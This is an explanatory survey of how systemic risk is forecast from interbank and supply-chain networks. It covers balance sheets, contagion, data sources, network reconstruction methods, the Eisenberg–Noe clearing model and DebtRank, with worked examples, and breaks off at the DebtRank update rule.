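# Forecasting systemic risk from interbank and supply-chain networks

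## What systemic risk is and what a forecast of it has to state

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread until a large part of the financial system or the economy stops working. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reports that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) drew up a similar definition for the G20 countries. *Systemic Risk*, from the international association of deposit insurers (IADI), gives the full definition, which is the risk that damage to some or all of the financial system disrupts financial services and may seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services.

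Researchers agree less on a definition, and *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) collects more than half a dozen competing ones. Lehar (2005) defined systemic risk as several financial institutions going bankrupt at the same time. The European Central Bank (ECB) defined it in 2009 as one institution's failure bringing down others. If a property crash ruins ten banks that have not lent to one another, that is a systemic event under Lehar's definition but not under the ECB's.

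Forecasters who work with networks start from the links, which are loans between banks and purchases between firms. The effect a link can have on a bank depends on the bank's balance sheet.

### A bank's balance sheet

A bank's assets are the things it owns and the money others must pay it, mostly loans. Its debts are what it must pay others. Customers' deposits belong here, because the bank has to hand them back on request. Equity, or net worth, is what remains of the assets after the debts. A bank with assets of 100 (say, billions of euros) might look like this:

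| Assets | Amount | Debts and equity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and firms | 80 | Customers' deposits | 75 |
| Loans to other banks | 15 | Borrowing from other banks | 20 |
| Cash | 5 | Equity | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

When equity reaches zero the bank is insolvent, and any further loss falls on its depositors and lenders. Leverage is assets divided by equity, here 100 / 5 = 20. One divided by leverage is the share of its assets the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent, here 5 percent. Losses make the bank more fragile by raising its leverage. If borrowers default on loans worth 3, equity falls to 2 and assets to 97. Leverage is then 48.5, and a further loss of about 2 percent of assets would make the bank insolvent.

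These figures are plausible. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, as saying that the leverage of the five major American investment banks reached 40 to 1 by one measure in 2007, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out a bank.

### Links between banks and between firms

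An interbank loan is a loan from one bank to another, often overnight. Customers deposit and withdraw money unpredictably, so a bank that is short of cash borrows from one with a surplus. Banks also trade derivatives with one another to protect themselves against changes in interest rates or currencies. Glasserman and Young explain in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2016) that the links through which banks share risks in this way also spread one bank's problems to others. *Stylized facts in money markets* (2024) describes a switch in the euro area towards secured lending, in which the borrower hands over securities that the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay.

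In an interbank network, each bank is a node and each debt is a link. A link has a direction, from one bank to the other, and a size, the amount of the debt. A node's degree is its number of links. The network's density is the share of possible links that exist, and it is usually low in interbank networks.

Craig and von Peter (2010), in *Interbank tiering and money center banks*, mapped the German interbank market from the central bank's register of large loans. In the second quarter of 2003, 1,802 banks were lending or borrowing, with about 11 links each on average, and 0.61 percent of all possible links existed. The paper then fits the network to an idealised core-and-periphery pattern, in which all core banks lend to each other, periphery banks never do, and each core bank both borrows from and lends to the periphery. The best fit put only 45 banks in the core, and 66 percent of the possible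 links between them existed. The network departed from the ideal in 2,406 places, equal to 12.2 percent of its links, mostly because periphery banks sometimes lent to each other directly. Those loans made up less than 2 percent of all interbank credit. The journal version, Craig and von Peter (2014), extended the data to 2012 and still found strong evidence of the pattern.

Most German banks are connected to one another through a few large ones. Which banks connect the others can depend on the kind of debt. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (Aarab, Gottron and colleagues, 2023) maps 114 euro area banking groups in separate networks for long-term loans, short-term loans, secured funding, holdings of each other's securities, and overlapping investments. The distribution of links per bank was different in each network, and combining the networks hid those differences.

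A supply link runs from a firm to another firm that buys from it. Researchers usually find these links in value-added tax records. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) uses Ecuador's records for 2015, which contain 86,385 firms and 3,373,861 links, or about 39 customers per firm. Such averages depend heavily on what firms must report. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2025) reports 5.7 links per firm in Hungary before the authorities lowered a reporting threshold in 2020 and 25.9 afterwards.

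### How trouble spreads, or appears in many places at once

Suppose a single bank borrowed all 15 in the table above and now fails, repaying only 60 percent. The example bank loses 6, more than its equity of 5, so it fails too, and its own lenders take losses. This is contagion, in which one institution's failure causes losses or failures at others through the links between them. The losses can travel in a circle and return to the bank where they began, so analysts need a special calculation to trace them.

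A loss can also pass along a link before anyone has failed to pay. The insurer AIG had sold several large banks guarantees, known as credit default swaps, on pools of debt that included risky mortgages. Glasserman and Young point out that in many cases the losses on those pools never reached the level at which AIG had to pay out on the guarantees. But the guarantees became more valuable as the mortgages deteriorated, which entitled the banks to demand more collateral. Those demands brought AIG down, and on 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, judging that a disorderly failure could add to the fragility of markets and weaken the economy (Federal Reserve, 2008).

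Withdrawal of funding starts on the liability side of the balance sheet. If the banks that lent the example bank 20 refuse to renew their loans, it must repay 20 with only 5 in cash, so it has to find another 15. It can call in the 15 that it has lent to other banks, but then those banks have the same problem. Or it can sell loans in a hurry. If buyers offer only three-quarters of what the loans are worth, the bank has to sell loans worth 20 to raise 15. The loss of 5 uses up its equity, even though every household and firm is still repaying its loans. The forced sale also lowers the market price of similar assets, so other holders lose money even if they lent the bank nothing.

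Both mechanisms followed the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. Lehman, an investment bank, had built up property holdings worth more than four times its equity, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, which invests in short-term debt and aims to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) reports that the fund held $785 million of Lehman debt and that its shares fell below a dollar. Over four weeks, funds of the same type lost $450 billion, 21 percent of their assets. Managers tried to sell assets to pay departing investors, and the resulting fall in prices gave other investors a reason to leave. Glasserman and Young think the days after the bankruptcy looked more like a run on funding than a cascade of defaults. They also consider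 it unresolved whether Lehman's failure set off the events that followed or whether those events would have happened anyway.

Many institutions can fail together without any links between them if they hold similar assets and one shock hits them all. This is called common exposure. American savings and loan institutions, which took deposits and made mortgages, had almost no direct exposure to each other, but hundreds of them had failed by the end of the 1980s, at an estimated cost of $160 billion. Rising interest rates had hurt all of them, and many had lent in the same regional property market. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a book chapter, calls this the "tsunami" model, as opposed to the "domino" model, in which one institution's failure brings down others linked to it. A map of who owes what to whom helps with the domino model, but it is of little use for the tsunami model unless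 it also records who holds the same assets.

Disruption at one firm can spread to its customers by leaving them short of inputs. How far it spreads depends on whether those customers can do without the missing input. Reisch and colleagues distinguish two types of production. In Leontief production, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, the scarcest essential input limits output, so a bakery that receives half its usual flour bakes half its usual bread, however much yeast it has. In linear production, inputs add up, so losing one lowers output without stopping it. Real firms combine the two. Disruption can also spread to suppliers, because a factory that stops producing stops buying. A shortage may also come from outside and affect many firms at once. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reports that war in the Middle East has disrupted the global supply of energy and other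 commodities.

### What a forecast has to specify

A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of "a banking crisis" has to define the crisis before anyone can check the forecast against events. For example, AIG failed in 2008 if failure includes rescue by the government, but not if it means only bankruptcy. The event may also concern the whole system or only part of it. *Banking stability measures* (Segoviano and Goodhart, 2009) computes separate measures for distress common to the system, distress between particular banks, and the cascade that might follow from one bank.

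A forecast must also state the threshold at which damage counts as systemic. Glasserman and Young list several possible measures of damage, including the number of banks that default, the equity that banks lose and the contraction of credit. These measures can rank events differently, because twenty small failures may destroy less equity than one large one.

A forecast must also state its horizon. If the risk is constant, a 25 percent probability over two years is about 13 percent over one year and a little over 1 percent over a month. The horizon also matters because the network's links change. Reisch and colleagues estimate that half of all Hungarian supply links disappear within 13 months. Interbank links can disappear faster in a crisis. In the market that *Reciprocity in Interbank Markets* (2024) examines, core banks lost so many links after the autumn of 2008 that by early 2009 the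 core was hard to tell from the periphery.

A chart in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2017) meets all these requirements. It plots the probability of at least two "credit events" (such as a missed payment) among 15 large euro area banks within two years. A reader also needs to know where such a number comes from. During the euro area debt crisis, the ECB put the risk of two or more major euro area banks failing at around one in four. Banking Day's *ECB warns on 'second round' affects* noted that this figure was a mechanical reading of credit default swap prices, not derived from the banks' fundamentals.

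The remaining item is whether the probability is conditional. Suppose that banks A and B each have a 2 percent chance of failing in the coming year. Those are unconditional probabilities. Suppose also that B fails in half of the cases in which A fails. The conditional probability that B fails, given that A does, is then 50 percent. Multiplying gives the chance that both fail:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

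So the chance that both fail is 1 percent, against 0.04 percent if the two failures were independent. A report on this pair of banks could correctly give either 50 percent, the chance that B fails if A does, or 1 percent, the chance that both fail. The 50 percent doesn't establish that A's failure would cause B's, since both may hold the same mortgages.

A forecast can be conditional on something other than a bank's failure. *Latent Fragility* (Bochmann, Hiebert and colleagues, 2023) makes the probability that banks default together depend on the financial cycle, the build-up and unwinding of borrowing across the whole system. Central banks' stress tests usually start from a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimate the losses that would follow. Glasserman and Young note that these tests typically do not include a probability distribution over scenarios. Such a test estimates the loss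 if the recession happens, but not how likely the recession is.

### Damage, vulnerability and timing

Much confusion about systemic risk forecasts comes from mixing up three questions, which differ in what the forecaster takes as given.

| Question | Taken as given | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damage: how much harm would one failure do? | That institution fails | The Federal Reserve on AIG |
| Vulnerability: which institutions would suffer most in a crisis? | A crisis happens | McCabe on money market funds |
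| Timing: is a crisis coming? | Only what is known today | The ECB on 15 large banks |

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Hundreds of savings and loan institutions failed, although any measure of the damage that one of them could do to the rest would have been close to zero. Forecasts of damage are also hard to check against events, because governments tend to rescue the institutions whose failure they fear most. The Federal Reserve's loan let AIG pay its bank counterparties, so nobody saw what AIG's collapse would have done to them.

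McCabe's work on money market funds separates vulnerability from timing unusually well. Among funds sold to institutional investors, those with higher yields over the previous year, more volatile flows of money, or a sponsoring company that markets considered riskier had larger outflows in the 2008 run. Of 116 such funds, ten shrank by more than half and 20 took in money. But in August 2007, when many funds held securities that had gone bad, similar measures were of little use in predicting which funds would see withdrawals. Outflows from the whole group were only about $14 billion, or 0.8 percent of assets, probably because investors trusted the sponsors to cover the losses, as the sponsors did. The measures identified which funds were exposed if a run began, but McCabe does not analyse the events that trigger one.

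Timing is harder partly because crises are rare, which leaves few cases to learn from and makes false alarms common. The network's structure may also change too slowly to help. Craig and von Peter found that a German core bank had a 94 percent chance of still being in the core a quarter later, and that the size and membership of the core stayed stable, apart from mergers, from 1999 to the end of 2007. This stability helps a supervisor decide which banks to watch, but the core looked much the same in calm years and just before the crisis, so its structure could not have shown when the crisis would come.

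## Finding out who is linked to whom

Craig and von Peter could map the German interbank market because Germany's central bank keeps a register of large loans. Many other countries have no such register. Banks usually arrange interbank loans privately, so often only the lender and borrower know the amount. Firms rarely publish the names of their suppliers. Analysts therefore piece the network together from available records and estimate the missing links from totals.

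### Records of lending between banks

The fullest record is a credit register, a database to which banks report their individual loans. Registers usually leave out small loans. *The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017) compares data from 25 financial markets and reports that Germany's register left out amounts below 1.5 million euros until the end of 2014 and below 1 million after that. AnaCredit, the euro area's register, starts at 25,000 euros and has monthly data from September 2018. It covers only lending by banks, so loans from private credit funds are missing.

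Some supervisors have only large-exposure reports, in which each bank lists the borrowers that owe it the most. If banks report only loans worth at least 10 percent of their capital, a default on one unreported loan could not make the lender insolvent, but defaults on a dozen could.

Central banks that run payment systems can see payments between banks, but usually not the reason for them. Analysts in Denmark and the Netherlands search these records for a payment that the receiving bank sends back shortly afterwards, and treat the two payments as an overnight loan. The Dutch network built this way leaves out longer loans and loans in which neither bank is Dutch.

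All these records are confidential. To compare the 25 markets, van Lelyveld and colleagues had each authority run the same code on its own data and send back only summary scores. Outside researchers usually have less data. *Network Contagion Dynamics in European Banking* (2025) uses European Banking Authority data, which give the total that each bank has lent to other banks but don't name the borrowers.

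### A combined map of the largest euro area banks

With access to nearly all the relevant data, Aarab and colleagues built networks of 114 euro area banking groups as they stood at the end of June 2021. They merged eight data sets, including AnaCredit, records of who holds which securities, and daily reports of secured lending. Much of the work was matching names, because the data sets identify companies in different ways and a loan by a subsidiary has to count as a loan by its parent.

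One of the networks records common exposure. If one group holds 5 shares of a security, another holds 3, and the price is 100 euros, the link between them is 3 × 100 = 300 euros, the value of their overlapping holdings.

Aarab and colleagues then simulated the failure of each group in turn and calculated its DebtRank, a score for the share of the network's economic value that its failure would put at risk. Most groups scored below 2 percent in the networks of long-term loans and of securities. The highest scores were about 5 percent for loans and 3 percent for securities, but they belonged to different groups, so a supervisor with data on loans alone would have misidentified the highest-scoring group for securities.

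A second simulation let losses, withdrawals of funding and forced sales interact. Most failures brought down no other group, but one brought down 43. Size was a poor guide to the damage, since some large groups caused no further failures and some smaller ones did. The results also depended heavily on how low a group's cash could fall before the simulation counted it as in distress. The base case set this threshold at 5 percent of the group's deposits and short-term borrowing. With a threshold of 20 percent, each of the ten most damaging groups brought down about 75 others. Even an analyst who knows the real links can therefore get very different forecasts from the same network by changing the threshold.

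The map also leaves out any group that the ECB does not supervise directly, so a loan to a bank in London or New York does not appear as a link.

### Records of trade between firms

Value-added tax records are the best source on supply links, because in some countries firms must report how much they sell to each business customer. The tax authority holds the data and gives a few researchers access to an anonymous version. According to Complexity Science Hub's *Supply chain data may provide a more accurate estimate of economic impact*, more than 160 countries have such a tax, but only about a dozen collect it in a way that reveals who supplies whom. These include Spain, Belgium, Hungary, India and China, but not Germany or Austria. The United States has no value-added tax.

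Even good tax data need cleaning and have gaps. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) removes one-off purchases from the Hungarian records for 2017. It also merges firms with the same owner, because some corporate groups report as one firm and others report separately. Industry codes were available for only about 70 percent of the firms, and foreign suppliers are missing because the records cover only trade within Hungary.

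Banks can see payments between their business customers. *Multi-scale reconstruction of large supply networks* (2024) uses 2022 customer payments from two Dutch banks, ABN AMRO and ING. For privacy reasons the banks did not share the data, and the researchers ran the same analysis separately on each set. Payments don't show what the customer bought. Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues (2023) note in *Reconstructing supply networks* that a bank's records also leave out firms that use other banks, and that some payments are unrelated to supplies.

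Analysts can buy commercial lists of firms' suppliers. FactSet, a data company, compiles one from several sources. The two most important, according to *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023), are shipping documents and the filings in which firms must name their main suppliers and customers under US accounting rules. The list consists mainly of publicly traded companies. In 2014 it captured about 16.4 percent of world output, according to *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023), and it does not give the value of the trade between two firms. Japan's main commercial database covers most firms except the very smallest. But *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) points out that it does not show which of a firm's plants supplies the goods, or what the goods are. An analyst needs both to work out what an earthquake in one region would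 interrupt.

Mungo and colleagues added up the firms in the known data sets and got fewer than 3 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly 300 million in the world.

### Estimating a banking network from totals

An analyst may know how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not the individual loans. For the 1,779 banks in one German data set, the analyst would have 3,558 totals and more than 3 million possible loans to estimate. A huge number of networks would fit those totals, and each reconstruction method is a rule for choosing among them.

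**Maximum entropy** spreads lending as evenly as the totals allow. If a bank accounts for 10 percent of all interbank borrowing, every other bank places about 10 percent of its lending with it. The estimated loan from bank i to bank j is proportional to Aᵢ × Lⱼ, where Aᵢ is i's total interbank lending and Lⱼ is j's total interbank borrowing. Banks don't lend to themselves, so the analyst sets those entries to zero and rescales the rest until they match the totals again. The method has the advantage of assuming nothing beyond the totals, but it ignores the known fact that real banks have few partners.

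**Minimum density** uses as few links as possible. Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, proposed it on the grounds that a lending relationship costs money, since the lender has to check and monitor the borrower. Finding the exact minimum would take too long in a large network, so they use a shortcut:

1. Pick a lender and a borrower at random, favouring pairs in which one has much more left to place than the other. Small banks then tend to deal with large ones, as they do in reality.
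2. Make the loan as large as both totals allow. A bank with 7 left to lend and a bank with 4 left to borrow get a loan of 4.
3. Subtract the loan from both totals and repeat until nearly all the lending has a place.

The full procedure sometimes rejects or removes a link, so that one bad early choice doesn't spoil the result.

The choice between the two methods can determine whether a forecast includes a crisis. Suppose three banks have each lent a total of 10 to the other two and borrowed a total of 10 from them. Maximum entropy gives six loans of 5, one from each bank to each of the others. Minimum density gives a ring of three loans of 10, in which bank 2 has lent to bank 1, bank 3 to bank 2, and bank 1 to bank 3. Suppose also that bank 1 then fails, and that a failed bank repays nothing.

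| Equity of each bank | Six loans of 5 | Ring of three loans of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Banks 2 and 3 lose 5 each and survive | Bank 2 loses 10 and fails, then bank 3 loses 10 and fails |
| 4 | Banks 2 and 3 lose 5 each and fail | Bank 2 loses 10 and fails, then bank 3 loses 10 and fails |

The two networks give different results only when equity is between 5 and 10. Banks fail in both networks if they have less and survive in both if they have more. The results also depend on how much a failed bank is assumed to repay. With equity of 7, bank 2 in the ring ends up only 3 short of what it owes, so if it paid out everything it had, bank 3 would lose at most 3 and survive.

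**Probabilistic methods** produce many networks instead of one. In the example, if bank 2 has lent x to bank 1, bank 3 must have lent it 10 − x, because bank 1 has borrowed 10 in total. The totals then determine the other four loans. Six loans of 5 correspond to x = 5, the ring to x = 10, and a ring in the opposite direction to x = 0. With equity of 7, bank 2 fails if x is at least 7, and bank 3 fails if x is 3 or less. Either failure brings down the other bank, which has then lost everything it lent. If every x from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the probability that all three banks fail is 60 percent. This figure depends on that assumption as well as on the totals.

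For larger networks, analysts often start from the probability that any two banks have a link:

pᵢⱼ = z fᵢ fⱼ / (1 + z fᵢ fⱼ)

Here f is a score for each bank, such as its total lending, and a larger z gives more links. With z = 0.1, the probability of a link is 91 percent between two banks that both score 10, 50 percent between a bank scoring 10 and a bank scoring 1, and 9 percent between two banks that both score 1. The analyst draws the links at random and then assigns amounts to them. In some versions, the banks' totals are correct only on average over many draws. *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) finds that if the network has too few links, the totals in a typical draw will be wrong, and that real financial networks can be that sparse.

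### How the estimates compared with real networks

Anand, Craig and von Peter tested both single-network methods on the German register for the second quarter of 2003. They computed each bank's totals, hid the individual loans, reconstructed the network and compared it with the real one.

| | Real network | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links in use | 0.59% | 92.8% | 0.11% |
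| Average number of borrowers per bank | 10.5 | 1,649 | 1.9 |
| Share of a bank's lending that goes to its largest borrower | 45% | 7% | 97% |
| Chance that two partners of a bank are also linked to each other | 33% | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| Share of banks in the core | 2.5% | 92.6% | 1.1% |

The networks reconstructed with maximum entropy had no division between core and periphery. Those reconstructed with minimum density did, but their core was less than half the real size, and they were missing nearly all the small clusters of banks that lend to one another.

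Anand, Craig and von Peter then ran a stress test on each network. They made each bank fail in turn while cutting every bank's capital ratio, a regulatory measure of equity, by 2 percentage points. On average, maximum entropy understated the contagion and minimum density overstated it, so they recommend using the two as a lower and an upper bound. The real result fell outside this range only when lenders lost close to 60 percent of each loan to a failed bank.

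The range is less reliable for the worst cases, which matter most for systemic risk. At the highest loss rates, 14 banks in the real network could each bring down more than 1,200 others. Every failure brought down fewer than 1,160 others in the maximum entropy network and fewer than 1,000 in the minimum density network. An analyst with only the two reconstructions would have underestimated the largest possible cascade.

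The direction of the error can also differ between countries. Mistrulli (2011), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, made a similar comparison with actual loans between Italian banks. Maximum entropy understated contagion there when lenders lost a small share of each loan, but overstated it when they lost a large share. One possible reason is that every bank lends to every other in the maximum entropy estimate, so small losses are spread too thinly to make any bank fail, while large ones reach banks that a real cascade would miss.

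Reconstruction is better at ranking banks than at estimating losses. In the German test, Anand, Craig and von Peter ranked the 100 largest banks by the damage their failure would cause. The rankings from both reconstructed networks had a correlation of about 80 percent with the ranking from the real network. A supervisor could use either method to decide which banks to watch, but neither estimates the losses dependably.

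The comparison tested seven methods on 25 markets with very different networks. Italy's interbank market used about 1 percent of its possible links, while Canada's, with six banks, used nearly all of them. Minimum density came closest to the real pattern of links in 17 markets. Maximum entropy and a related method were usually better at reproducing loan sizes and at ranking banks by DebtRank. Among the probabilistic methods, the one by Cimini and colleagues (2015) clearly performed best.

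Scores for predicted links can mislead because most pairs of banks have no link. In the German network, an analyst who predicted no links would be correct for about 99.4 percent of pairs. Mungo and colleagues think it is more useful to test whether analysts can get the right answer to their question from the reconstructed network. A network can fail this test even when its link scores are good. For instance, a possible warning signal in Dutch interbank data disappears in reconstructed networks.

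Researchers still use maximum entropy despite its known bias. Sbaraglia, Guo and Zedda (2026) extended it to several countries at once in *Extending Maximum-Entropy Interbank Reconstruction to a Multi-Country Framework with Cross-Border Exposures*.

To infer who supplies whom, analysts need to know what each firm makes as well as its total sales and purchases, because what a firm makes determines what it buys. Mungo and colleagues give the example that steel makers buy more iron than sugar. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) reconstructs the networks of six economies from aggregate data and finds that a firm's size is a poor predictor of its ESRI, the share of the country's output lost if that firm stops producing. The method does not reproduce local patterns, such as two firms that supply each other, and the paper presents the result as a placeholder until better data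 exist.

### What is lost when firms become sectors

Analysts without firm data can use input-output tables, which nearly every country publishes. These show how much each industry buys from every other, typically for 50 to 500 industries. But firms in the same industry can have very different customers. Complexity Science Hub gives the example of two metal companies, one selling mostly to car makers and the other mostly to builders. If the first stops production, car makers suffer and builders hardly notice, but a forecast based on a table with a single metals industry spreads the damage over both.

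In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023) compared the purchases of firms in the same industry, using data on 243,399 Hungarian firms and 1,104,141 supply links in 2019. For each pair of firms, they calculated how far the purchases overlap. If one firm buys half its inputs from industry A and half from industry B, and the other buys everything from A, the overlap is 50 percent. Among makers of computers and electronics, the average overlap was 14 percent for firms with one to five suppliers and 34 percent for those with more than 35. Their sales overlapped even less.

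Diem and colleagues simulated 1,000 crises modelled on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test how using industry networks instead of firm networks affects loss forecasts. Each industry's total shock was the same in every crisis, but the affected firms differed. The researchers traced the losses separately through each network. The industry network gave a lower loss in all 1,000 cases, by up to 37 percent.

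Random errors would have gone in both directions, but these went in only one, probably because of Leontief production. If an industry consists of two equal bakeries, and one loses all its flour and the other all its yeast, neither can bake and output falls to zero. But the industry's accounts still show half the flour and half the yeast, which looks like enough for half the usual bread.

The 37 percent is the gap between two models' results, and the firm-level model also makes simplifying assumptions, such as that each firm makes only one product. Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, reports that the firm-level model's results were much closer to the actual recession in the second quarter of 2020.

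## Calculating how one bank's losses reach the others

From a real or reconstructed network, an analyst can calculate how much each bank loses when one gets into trouble. The simplest way is to assume that lenders lose a fixed share of every loan to a failed bank, as Anand, Craig and von Peter did with the German network. But what a failed bank can repay depends on what other banks repay to it, and their payments may depend on its own. Eisenberg and Noe showed how to calculate all the payments at once in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), and most later methods modify their model.

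### The clearing model

The analyst starts with a matrix of debts, which has a row for each debtor bank and a column for each creditor bank. Each bank also has outside assets, such as mortgages, and outside debts, such as deposits. The calculation assumes that shareholders receive nothing until the bank has paid its debts. It also assumes that a bank that can't pay in full divides everything it has among its creditors pro rata, meaning in proportion to what it owes each one.

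The total that bank i pays is then:

pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ)

Here dᵢ is everything bank i owes, cᵢ is the value of its outside assets, and xᵢ is the loss on them. The share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i is aⱼᵢ, so the sum is what bank i receives from other banks. Each bank pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is less. A clearing vector is a list of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at once.

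In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) illustrate the model with a large bank at the centre of four small ones.

| | Centre | Each small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assets | 150 | 50 |
| Loan to the centre | – | 10 |
| Outside debts | 100 | 55 |
| Debts to the small banks | 40 | – |
| Equity | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the centre's outside assets lose value. Its debts are 140 in total, and it owes 10 of this to each small bank.

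| Loss on the centre's outside assets | 10 | 80 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the centre has left | 140 | 70 | 56 |
| Share of its debts that it pays | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| What each small bank receives | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Each small bank's assets, against debts of 55 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Banks in default | None | Centre | All five |

A loss of 10 uses up the centre's equity but causes no losses at the other banks. A loss of 80 halves the centre's payments, which leaves the small banks with no equity but still able to pay their debts. Any larger loss makes all five banks default.

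The damage from the loss of 94 depends on what the analyst counts. The banks' shareholders lose all their equity, 30 in total. The centre's outside creditors lose 60 and those of the small banks lose 1 each, 64 in total, which brings the combined losses to 94. Glasserman and Young prefer to add every unpaid debt, including debts between banks, to the original loss, arguing that contracts between banks have a value of their own. Their measure gives 182 for the same event.

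### Debts that run in a circle

In this example losses travel only outwards from the centre. Glasserman and Young also consider a version in which the small banks owe money to one another in a ring. If each small bank owes 55 to the next one, and the last owes 55 to the first, each bank's debts rise to 110, half of them to outside creditors. Its equity is still 5, because it has also lent 55 more.

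To find the payments after a loss of 94, the analyst begins by assuming that every bank pays in full and then corrects the figures round by round:

1. The centre can pay only 40 percent, so each small bank gets 4 from it. With 50 in outside assets and 55 from its neighbour, the small bank has 109, which is 1 short of its debts.
2. Half of that shortfall falls on the next bank in the ring. Each small bank therefore receives 54.5 from its neighbour, not 55, and is 1.5 short.
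3. The shortfall grows to 1.75 in the next round, then to 1.875, and approaches 2.

Payments never rise from one round to the next and can't go below zero, so the procedure always converges to a clearing vector. In this example, each small bank pays 108 of the 110 it owes. The ring doubles each small bank's unpaid debt from 1 to 2, but outside creditors still lose only 1 per bank.

Eisenberg and Noe's own algorithm finds the solution faster. As *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains, the analyst lists the banks that can't pay, solves the equations for that list, checks whether the resulting losses add any banks, and repeats until the list stops growing. The number of rounds is also the number of waves of default, which Eisenberg and Noe suggested as a measure of how serious a shock is. The loss of 94 causes two waves, in which the centre defaults first and then the four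 small banks default together.

Sometimes more than one set of payments solves the equations. If two banks owe each other 10 and have no other assets or debts, each can pay only what it receives from the other, so any equal payments from 0 to 10 are a solution. Glasserman and Young show that the solution is unique if a chain of debts leads from every bank to some creditor outside the network, a condition that ordinary banks with depositors meet.

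Without that condition, the basic model can have more than one solution. *Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* (2021) gives an exact test for uniqueness and finds that every bank has the same equity in all the solutions. Stachurski (2022), in a paper with the same main title as Eisenberg and Noe's, proves that there is always exactly one solution if we assume that a system with no outside cash pays nothing.

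### How much creditors recover

The basic model tends to underestimate contagion, because when a bank falls 1 short on its debts, its creditors lose exactly 1 in total and nobody else reacts. Most changes that make the model more realistic raise the estimate. The table shows how much they raise it for the original five banks without the ring.

| Assumption | Loss at the centre that wipes out the small banks' equity | Extra data |
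|---|---|---|
| Basic clearing model | 80 | None |
| Creditors recover 80 percent of a failed bank's assets | 62.5 | Recoveries in past bank failures |
| Each unit of shortfall costs creditors another 0.5 | 56.7 | Costs of past bank failures |
| Forced sales lower the price of outside assets by 5 percent | 45 | Each bank's holdings, and how far sales move prices |
| The centre pays its outside creditors first | 30 | Legal priority of each debt |
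| Creditors recover 50 percent of a failed bank's assets | Just over 10 | Recoveries in past bank failures |
| DebtRank | 5 | None, and it can do without outside debts |

Bankruptcy costs include legal fees, delays in paying creditors, and the loss of services that the bank provided to the economy. *Failure and rescue in an interbank network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) adds these costs to the clearing model, so creditors' losses jump when a bank defaults. Suppose creditors recover 80 percent of a failed bank's assets. If the centre loses 10, it still pays all 140 it owes. If it loses 11, it has 139 left, of which creditors get 111.2, so one more unit of loss costs them 28.8. If creditors recover only half, any loss above 10 leaves them with less than 70, and all five banks default.

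Glasserman and Young let the costs grow with the shortfall instead. A loss of 57 leaves the centre 47 short, and if each unit of shortfall destroys another 0.5, the costs raise the shortfall to 70.5, more than half the centre's debts. Bankruptcy costs then add almost nothing to creditors' losses when a bank only just fails, so the two approaches differ most for narrow failures. Glasserman and Young consider 0.5 high and conclude that bankruptcy costs must be quite large to make much difference to expected losses.

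With bankruptcy costs, the choice between several solutions does matter. If two banks have each lent the other 10, and each also has outside assets of 6 and outside debts of 5, then each has assets of 16 and debts of 15, so both can pay in full. But suppose both fail and creditors recover half of a failed bank's assets. Each bank then receives 3 from the other, has 9 in total, and pays out 4.5, of which 3 goes to the other bank. This solution is also consistent, even though neither bank's outside assets have changed. Rogers and Veraart show that one solution always has the highest payments, and that an analyst can find it by letting banks fail in succession until only solvent ones remain. An analyst who uses that solution is choosing the least damaging possible outcome.

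The order in which a bank pays its creditors matters too. If the centre had to pay its outside creditors first, a loss of 30 would leave it with 120, and after paying them 100 it would have only 20 for the small banks, half of what it owes them. Some models make this assumption and therefore find more contagion. Glasserman and Young object that a bank's creditors of the same legal rank include both banks and non-banks, so it is hard to justify ranking them by type. The basic model also treats all debts as due at once, although they fall due on different dates. Kusnetsov's thesis on clearing models shows that this simplification can make analysts underestimate systemic risk.

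### Losses before anyone defaults

In the clearing model, the small banks lose nothing until the bank at the centre has lost all its equity. In practice, lenders may write down a loan as soon as the borrower weakens. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank rules, estimated that about two-thirds of the losses from counterparty credit risk in 2007–2009 came from such write-downs and a third from defaults (cited by Glasserman and Young).

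Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, designed the score that Aarab and colleagues calculated for euro area banking groups. It counts these early losses as well as defaults. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *DebtRank*, derived a more general version from banks' balance sheets. They assume that if a borrower loses a tenth of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by a tenth. The update rule is:

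hᵢ(t+1) = min(1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ / Eᵢ) × [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1)])

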